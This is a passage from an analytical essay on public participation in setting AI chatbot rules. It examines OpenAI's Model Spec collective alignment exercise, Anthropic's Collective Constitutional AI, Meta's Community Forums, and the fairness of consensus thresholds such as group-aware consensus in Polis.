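If a fifth of participants will object whatever the Spec says, rewriting it can't raise agreement. If participants agree with one another but the company overrules them on one pair in five, it could stop doing so. OpenAI's 80% agreement figure is presumably a mixture of the two. To separate them, OpenAI would need to report how often participants agreed with one another as well as how often they agreed with the ranker. This is feasible, since Hitzig and colleagues measured agreement between participants in their later study.

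Responses to a single request are weak evidence of whether the public is divided. If 60% of the whole pool preferred one answer to another, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that most of the 17 people who saw the request preferred the other. Patterns across many requests are more reliable. The data are also too limited to compare countries with much confidence, since participants outside the United States averaged fewer than 40 per country.

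### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec, both aimed at the largest disagreements between participants and the ranker. In the automated version, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and gave it to the ranker. The model kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

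This test favours whichever side has more people. If 60% of participants prefer an answer that the Spec ranks lower, reversing the rule raises agreement from 40% to 60%, although the other 40% now object. If participants are evenly split, neither rule does better and the question produces no proposal. OpenAI says it concentrated on preferences "shared across the crowd", but it reports no threshold for how widely shared they had to be.

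In the other version, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each draft, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. OpenAI found that the researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

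OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It lists this as a limitation and accepts that its interpretation may not match what people meant. Soon afterwards, 685 of the original participants returned for Hitzig and colleagues' study and ranked new answers. OpenAI could have checked its interpretation then, with little extra effort, by adding a few questions about the proposed rules.

OpenAI classified each proposal as a clarification, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, or a change of principle. It then reviewed the proposals internally, considering product changes already under way, safety policy, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and risks that the participants' answers couldn't reveal.

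They were also less willing to change rules high in the Spec's hierarchy. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates platform-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules on erotica and targeted political manipulation were both at platform level. Participants therefore had the least chance of changing the Spec on two of the subjects where they disagreed with it most.

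### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and declined

OpenAI says it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Two second-hand summaries describe specific cases. OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, published *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), and LLMBase, a company that sells access to chatbots, published *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The summaries agree on one adopted change and on the two main proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt. OwnYourAI calls the adopted change "one of" several, so there were probably others. The table also lists the questions that divided participants, which OpenAI left for future research.

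| Proposal or question | Who disagreed | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever its subject | Nobody on the principle, but the wording was unclear | Adopted | The change clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more tailored political content | Many participants and the company | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
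| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Participants and the company, over timing | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |
| Questions on which participants were split | Participants with one another | Left for later study | No single default would satisfy everyone |

The adopted change concerned the rule on political manipulation. As OwnYourAI reproduces it, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" if it didn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text keeps that condition but allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a specific politician, party or campaign.

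The new wording separates the person a text is about from the people it is meant to persuade. Suppose a user wants a speech criticising a named senator. Under the old wording, a cautious model might have refused because the request involved an individual. Under the new wording, the senator is the subject and the general public is the audience, so the model can write the speech. It still shouldn't write a version that plays on the fears of elderly widows in one district.

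The user may not be able to do much with the speech, though. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page on its usage policies, bans generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Someone who read only the Spec, which governs what the model writes, would overestimate how much political freedom the change gave users, because the usage policies govern what people do with that writing.

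Many participants had wanted to go further and let the model tailor political content. OpenAI's objection is strong. Participants judged one request at a time, and one letter written for one voter looks harmless, but a campaign could send a different letter to each of a million voters. OpenAI points out that the study wasn't designed to make people consider effects on that scale. But OpenAI designed the study and could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. If most had still wanted tailored content, OpenAI could have overruled them openly. As things stand, nobody knows whether the public and the company disagree about political targeting or participants hadn't thought about it.

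OpenAI did not soften its position in the following months. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* commits the company to preventing the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

A large share of participants supported allowing erotica. OwnYourAI reports that this matched what OpenAI already intended to do, and that OpenAI deferred the change because it wanted proper safeguards first. The public vote therefore added support to an existing plan but did not speed it up. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotic content without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. That is a fair reason to treat the result cautiously, and it would have been equally fair if participants had opposed erotica.

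### Who approves the rules, and whether models follow them

OpenAI staff make the final decisions about the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and that a broad set of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public can send feedback and take part in studies. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

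According to the same post, staff often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. Participants in the August exercise could not do this because they worked alone and judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another.

Even an adopted change takes effect only if the models follow it. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and says training can lag behind. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 came out before the August change, so the audit doesn't measure whether the new wording helped. It suggests, however, that some users were already getting political content that the Spec prohibited when OpenAI declined participants' request to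 allow more of it.

### OpenAI's return to the data in 2026

The January 2026 study by Hitzig and colleagues is the closest OpenAI has come to repeating the 2025 exercise. Three of that exercise's four core contributors worked on the study, and in March OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment. These posts don't establish whether the work still belongs to a separate team.

The study focused much more on disagreement among participants. The researchers released two versions of the criteria that people had rated or written for each request. CoVal-full includes conflicting criteria and has about 15 per request. CoVal-core usually has four, chosen because people rated them highly and the researchers considered them compatible.

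One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for leaving out moral and religious commentary, another for including relevant Islamic context, and a third for pointing out patriarchal power dynamics. The core version has criteria for a neutral tone and cited economic advantages, but also for mentioning the effects on gender equality. The participant who wanted no moral or religious commentary would probably object to the mention of gender equality, and the one who wanted Islamic context would find it missing.

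Whether criteria are compatible is also a matter of judgement. In another request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would see that affirmation as an opinion. The researchers scored GPT-5's chat version as meeting both criteria, although its suggested script left a blank for what the family believed.

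The full version preserves conflict only until someone calculates a score from it. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

Contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

Averaging again cancels out disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, it has no effect on the score. Criteria that participants wrote themselves have a different problem, because only the author rated them. An author's rating of 10 contributes 10 to the score, the same as a criterion that sixteen people rated at 5 on average. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula isn't necessarily the best one and invite others to try alternatives with the raw data.

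Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people: 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The full and core versions ranked answers the same way in about 90% of comparisons, which the researchers take as a sign that the core version keeps most of the useful information. But both tests mainly reward predicting common preferences, so a minority's criteria could disappear from the core version without affecting the results much. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

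The paper presents the dataset as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing how models behave, not as a set of proposed rules. The dataset could still improve the next revision of the Spec. Before changing a rule, OpenAI could check which criteria participants rated in opposite ways and consider letting users choose between them. In its August post, OpenAI had already raised the possibility of several defaults for people with different values.

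### The principle that Anthropic adopted

In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from its Collective Constitutional AI research. It did not replace Claude's constitution with the 75 principles in the public constitution from that research.

The broad seed statement about marginalized communities had failed to reach consensus, so Anthropic adopted a narrower principle on accessibility for people with disabilities. The choice was easy because both opinion groups had supported accessibility and no principle already in Claude's constitution conflicted with it.

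The pilot's cut-off therefore mattered less than it seemed. A statement that scored just above 0.723 entered the public constitution, but it usually had no more effect on Claude than one that scored just below. Anthropic's staff made the selection that affected Claude, and they picked one principle out of 75.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains the company's reasoning at length instead of listing short principles. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts while writing the document. Consulting experts isn't a public process, and it doesn't establish whether the 2023 votes influenced the new text.

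### What Meta says it changed

Meta names one product change on its overview page for the Community Forums, updated in March 2026. It says the 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse played "a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Creators can use it on Horizon, Meta's virtual reality platform. The example does not show how Meta handled the disagreements over chatbots.

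An outsider can confirm that mute assist exists but not that the forum led to it. Confirming the link would require knowing what Meta's engineers had planned before the forum and what participants said about the idea.

Broxmeyer wrote in April 2024 that teams had been reviewing the findings of the 2023 forum on chatbots because they could help plan future work. Meta similarly says on its overview page that the forums address long-term questions, so the results may take time to apply and may influence several decisions. This is reasonable, since Meta picks topics that go beyond a single product. But it also allows the company to credit a forum with almost any later decision that happens to match the results, and to say nothing about the decisions that don't.

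Meta could let readers check its claims by publishing a table of the proposals from each forum, with the vote, the current setting in its products and the date of any change. For example, it could state whether users can now see and delete what a chatbot remembers, as large majorities in every country wanted. No setting for human-like chatbots would have satisfied everyone, but Meta could say which one it chose and why.

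## Objections to filtering by consensus and the replies

Even if Anthropic had trained Claude on all 75 public principles, critics could still object to how the team turned votes into principles. Several of their objections apply to any process that keeps only widely supported statements. Defenders of a threshold also have a good case, which starts from the fact that a chatbot's rules apply to people who never agreed to them.

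### Why a binding rule needs wide agreement

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that a public constitution also binds users who disagreed with it. Under simple majority rule, one large group could write all of the constitution's principles.

In the Anthropic pilot, the larger opinion group could have outvoted the smaller one. A Polis chart in Huang and colleagues' paper puts 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. These add up to more than the 1,002 participants they report, so the figures are approximate at best. Under majority rule, if the larger group had voted as a bloc, it could have passed any statement with about 65% of the vote. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus (GAC) partly to protect against this "tyranny of the majority". With the cut-off at 0.723, a statement would fail if about 108 members of the smaller group did not agree with it, even if everyone else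 did.

This protection applies to every vote, whereas some methods protect minorities only on average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) draws this distinction for the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to turn individual opinions into a statement for the whole group. In experiments, minority opinions influenced the winning statement on average. The paper argues that a claim of common ground requires a guarantee that minorities always have some influence and can avoid the statements they disagree with most. A GAC threshold lets a minority block such statements if Polis has identified it as a group.

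A divided statement also gives the company no mandate. Suppose 90% of one group wants a chatbot to write political messages for individual voters, and 90% of the other group doesn't. A company that adopted either rule in the public's name would misrepresent a large part of the public. But the chatbot still has to respond when a user asks for such a message, and if the constitution has no rule, the company's default applies. Leaving the statement out is therefore defensible only if the company takes responsibility for that default.

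Huang and colleagues also appeal to fair procedure, citing Iason Gabriel's argument that AI alignment should look for principles people widely consider fair, through a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage. People may accept the principles such a process produces even if they dislike some of them. The critics mostly dispute whether a consensus threshold is fair in this sense.

### Vague principles and the disputes they postpone

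Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed all ten of OpenAI's grant projects and heard from six of the teams by interview or email. They found that most teams had asked for abstract principles and assumed that people should agree on them. They object that people can't tell from a principle when someone has upheld it, or what to do when it conflicts with another. They also suspect that the more universal a value is, the less it helps people decide what to do. For example, Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it's unclear how a developer would apply this to everyday requests.

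The public constitution includes principles that favour the response that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". The grader model can't apply the first without an assumption about who must find the response acceptable, and participants with different values would have disagreed about that.

But consensus thresholds also reject some vague statements and pass some specific ones. "The AI should act in support of democracy" is very broad, and it failed. The rules that an AI should ask for clarification when a question is unclear and should immediately identify itself as an AI are fairly specific, and both passed. In the Collective Dialogues sessions, 90% supported a rule against helping someone make explosives. People seem able to agree on specific behaviour when they see no conflict of values in it. When a statement is vague, voters may not notice a conflict that exists.

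Moats and Ganguly would rather start from particular uses of AI. They held a small, informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who had ChatGPT write quiz questions. The researchers expected culturally unfamiliar examples to be a problem, but a teacher said they wouldn't be a barrier. The concern that came up instead was that students could learn to predict the questions if ChatGPT wrote similar ones for schools across the country. This would probably never have come up in a vote on general principles. In *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, Groves and colleagues similarly found that participatory methods work well only if the organisers clearly understand the context in which people will use the system. This condition is difficult to meet for a general-purpose chatbot.

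Defenders can reply that a principle doesn't have to settle every case. Huang and colleagues suggest collecting principles at several levels of detail and also asking people to judge particular responses. The Case Law for AI Policy team sees its cases as a supplement to a constitution, though it told Moats and Ganguly that a developer could retrain a model entirely on cases. Even then, as Moats and Ganguly acknowledge, someone would have to decide between participants' preferences in the most divisive cases. An organiser using cases might still need a threshold, but people would have a better idea of what they were agreeing to.

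### How far the result depends on technical choices

The division into groups, like the cut-off, was a choice, and it could decide whether a statement passed. The table shows what would happen if 108 of the 1,094 people in the Polis chart did not agree with a statement and everyone else did, so overall agreement is 90% in every row.

| Where the 108 people are | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | GAC | Result |
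|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the smaller group | 100% | 72% | 0.72 | Fails |
| Spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Passes |
| All in the larger group | 85% | 100% | 0.85 | Passes |

GAC should work this way if the groups reflect real differences of opinion, but Gelauff's re-analysis of Polis data gives some reason to doubt that they do. He recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations, using the final votes and the software's own limits but without building on earlier rounds of the calculation. He got the same number as Polis in 70 conversations, a higher number in 33 and a lower one in 9. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, but two reasonable calculations from the same votes gave different numbers in three out of eight conversations. He gives no separate result for Anthropic's pilot.

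Using a different number of groups wouldn't necessarily have changed the constitution much. Anthropic's team filled it from the top of the ranking, so if a third group had lowered every score by the same proportion, the same statements would have been included, with a lower cut-off. Only statements on which the new groups differed would have moved up or down. Gelauff also found that the calculation's random starting point hardly matters, since different starting points gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

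This objection does not apply to statements with very high or very low support. A statement with 97% overall support would pass under almost any division into groups of a few hundred people, while one with 40% would fail under every division because support in at least one group would have to be 40% or lower.

The statements in between are more doubtful, and many were already uncertain under the original grouping because each had received few votes.

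In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) argues that the legitimacy of online deliberation depends on the algorithms behind it, yet there is almost no research on which algorithms these platforms should use. He doesn't expect a single right answer, because people can define inclusion in several ways. But he thinks designers should state their definition so that others can judge it.

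It seems fair to ask organisers to show how much their results depend on the cut-off, since they can't find a correct one. Huang and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive their results are to the choices they made. Using their public data, someone could repeat the selection with two to five groups and several cut-offs, then mark the statements that pass every time. Those statements would have a much stronger claim to be the public's rules than the ones that pass only under Anthropic's settings.

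### Whether the same people keep losing

A threshold can be fair for each statement and still produce a constitution that ignores a large group. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) makes this argument about Polis's list of the most supported comments. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only the first set appears on the list. Polis has a second procedure to reduce this problem.

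Group-aware consensus (GAC) prevents a 51% majority from choosing every statement in the constitution, but it doesn't reserve any for the other 49%. If each side forms its own opinion group and rejects the other's statements, both sides' statements score zero. This treats the two sides equally, but the constitution then leaves out everything that either side specifically wanted.

*Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that raises a further problem, and mentions the Anthropic pilot as one place where organisers have to combine votes for and against. In the example, 100 voters choose ten winners from 27 candidates, which could equally be statements. The table adds the GAC that each set of winners would have if the 60 voters and the 40 voters were separate opinion groups, calculated from plain percentages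 with "neutral" treated as a pass.

| Candidates | 60 voters | 40 voters | Approvals minus disapprovals | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (10 candidates) | Neutral | Approve | 40 | 0 |
| Set 2 (7 candidates) | Approve | Disapprove | 20 | 0 |
| Set 3 (10 candidates) | Approve | Neutral | 60 | 0 |

If the organiser subtracts disapprovals from approvals, set 3 takes all ten places. The 40 voters avoid the candidates they oppose but get none of those they want. They could claim four places for set 1 in proportion to their numbers.

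GAC does worse on this example because it counts a pass the same as a disagreement. All 27 candidates score zero, although nobody opposes set 1 or set 3. An organiser could avoid this by counting disagreements separately from passes. A statement that 40% want and nobody opposes could reasonably go into a constitution, though the organiser shouldn't describe it as something the whole public asked for.

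Some evidence suggests that people prefer results chosen for how well they represent people. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample saw different summaries of public opinion. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm, a method for combining individual preferences, than by one from Polis. But feeling represented by a summary is easier than accepting a rule, because a summary can include statements that contradict one another.

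Individuals inside a group can also lose repeatedly. In the Anthropic pilot, every principle in the public constitution could have passed even if the same 100 or so members of the smaller group had rejected them all. This is unlikely to have happened, because an advantage of building groups from votes is that people who dissent together that consistently would probably have been put in their own group. But the software can form at most five groups, and it sorts people by their position on a two-dimensional map, so it could miss a minority that stands out on a single subject.

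The published votes would allow a direct test of the worry about permanent losers. Someone could take the successful statements each participant voted on and calculate the share that participant supported. The worry would be much weaker if nearly everyone supported most of them. If a few dozen people opposed most of them, the organisers would know whose objections to read first.

### When a minority needs a rule

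A group-sensitive threshold is better at stopping a rule than at passing one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants are blind and vote alike on rules that affect blind users. The next table compares two ways Polis might group the participants. Either the blind participants are split equally between two groups of 500, or they form one group and the other 950 people form the second.

| Proposal | GAC if the 50 are split between two groups | GAC if the 50 have their own group |
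|---|---|---|
| A rule the 50 oppose and everyone else supports | 0.90 (passes) | 0 (fails) |
| A rule the 50 need and 80% of others support | 0.66 (fails) | 0.80 (passes) |
| A rule the 50 need and 60% of others support | 0.38 (fails) | 0.60 (fails) |

If Polis puts the 50 blind people in a group of their own, they can block a harmful rule and help pass one that most others already favour. If Polis splits them up, they can do almost nothing, since even their unanimous support lowers the share needed among everyone else only from about 85% to 84%. Polis would probably split them, because blind people have no particular reason to agree with one another about politics, privacy or the other subjects they vote on. If 40% of the others don't support a rule, it fails under either grouping, however badly the 50 need it.

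The public constitution fits this pattern. It includes a statement supporting accessibility for people with disabilities, which burdens other users very little. The statement that failed was about prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities, which implies giving other people's needs lower priority. But Huang and colleagues don't give the votes on either statement, so it's also possible that people found the broader statement unclear, or that some members of those communities voted against it.

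Defenders of the threshold have a strong reply, which is that a minority's right to block rules doesn't give it a right to impose them. If a minority could impose a rule on an unwilling majority, the majority would have the same complaint about binding rules that justified the threshold.

Kraiczy and colleagues explore two ways of relating these rights. The first counts blocking an unwanted candidate as much as electing a wanted one, so a minority that has blocked several may be entitled to fewer places. The second holds that people deserve representation regardless of what they have blocked. It gives each voter a budget for "buying" candidates, and opponents impose a "virtual tax" that raises a candidate's price. A minority can still get a rule that some people oppose, but it has to spend more of its budget.

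For AI rules, treating the two rights separately seems better. Having stopped an unrelated rule doesn't help someone who can't use a chatbot. But even this method requires a minority to be large enough to win a place, so it would do little for 50 people in 1,000. A company could instead ask a separate sample of the affected people what they need, then ask the wider public only whether it objects. Moats and Ganguly note that only the Inclusive AI team specifically recruited groups that a representative sample might neglect, namely people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South.

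### Claims of unity and unearned legitimacy

When organisers publish only the statements that passed, the public looks more united than it is. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) warns that a premature consensus can silence disagreement and weaken legitimacy. It focuses on "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision, and treats their dissent as useful information.

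Some of the organisers' claims go too far. Huang and colleagues write that their results suggest public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". Konya and colleagues describe even their initial draft policy as "a strong reflection of informed public consensus", though it was based on answers with high bridging support and nobody had yet voted on its clauses.

High agreement is also normal on Polis. In the conversations Gelauff studied, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Statements written by participants won a majority more often (84.2%) than the organisers' seed statements (70.1%). Participants seem to submit many statements that most people would accept. The low polarization in the Anthropic pilot may therefore reflect how people use Polis as much as their views on AI.

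Critics might also suspect that moderators create some of the agreement by removing controversial statements. In Gelauff's data, statements that moderators removed after at least ten votes had drawn 9.3 points less agreement than comparable statements, mostly because more people had passed. The increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This suggests that moderators mainly removed statements people found confusing or uninteresting. However, the data don't cover statements removed before anyone could vote, when a moderator could most easily hide a dispute.

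Organisers can fix the false impression of unity by publishing the failed statements and their votes beside the successful ones. Huang and colleagues released their data, and they say they tried not to claim that their participants represented the will of the whole US public. But few people will download a dataset to see what a constitution leaves out, so the list of failed statements belongs in the same document as the constitution.

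The charge of unearned legitimacy is harder to answer. Critics call participation that mainly benefits the organiser "participation-washing", and *Going public* cites earlier research on how extractive such methods can be. Moats and Ganguly describe one form, in which a company uses narrow participation to hold off meaningful regulation. They quote Marci Harris of PopVox, who told a civic technology conference that these exercises are merely "market research" if nothing is at stake.

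OpenAI was open about this risk, and its call for proposals cited a paper on participation-washing. According to Moats and Ganguly, the teams they spoke to were mostly happy with the programme and said OpenAI hadn't tried to steer them. But many thought the company wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan.

Anthropic's participants had more reason to expect influence. In the instructions, the team asked them to vote on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and told them that by voting they would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab. The team did train a research model on the result, which kept the promise in a narrow sense. A participant who read those instructions would probably have been surprised to learn that Claude later received only one new principle.

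This criticism is mainly about who has power, since a company could ignore divided opinions as easily as shared ones. Meta's forums had no consensus threshold and faced similar questions about what the company would do with the answers. Filtering makes the problem somewhat worse, though, because a constitution that shows no dissent looks more like a mandate than a table of split votes does.

*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) describes a process in Paris that dealt with both problems. Members of the city's permanent citizens' assembly began with 43 ideas about homelessness. They met politicians and civil servants three times to work out which ideas were feasible, which they could combine and which the city was already carrying out. Together they wrote a bill with 20 measures, which the assembly approved unanimously and the city council adopted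 in July 2024. More than half the ideas disappeared as separate proposals, but the people who had proposed them took part in the cutting and voted on the final text. The assembly also has a formal role under the council's rules, and the city committed to reviewing progress after a year. None of the AI companies gave its participants a role like that.
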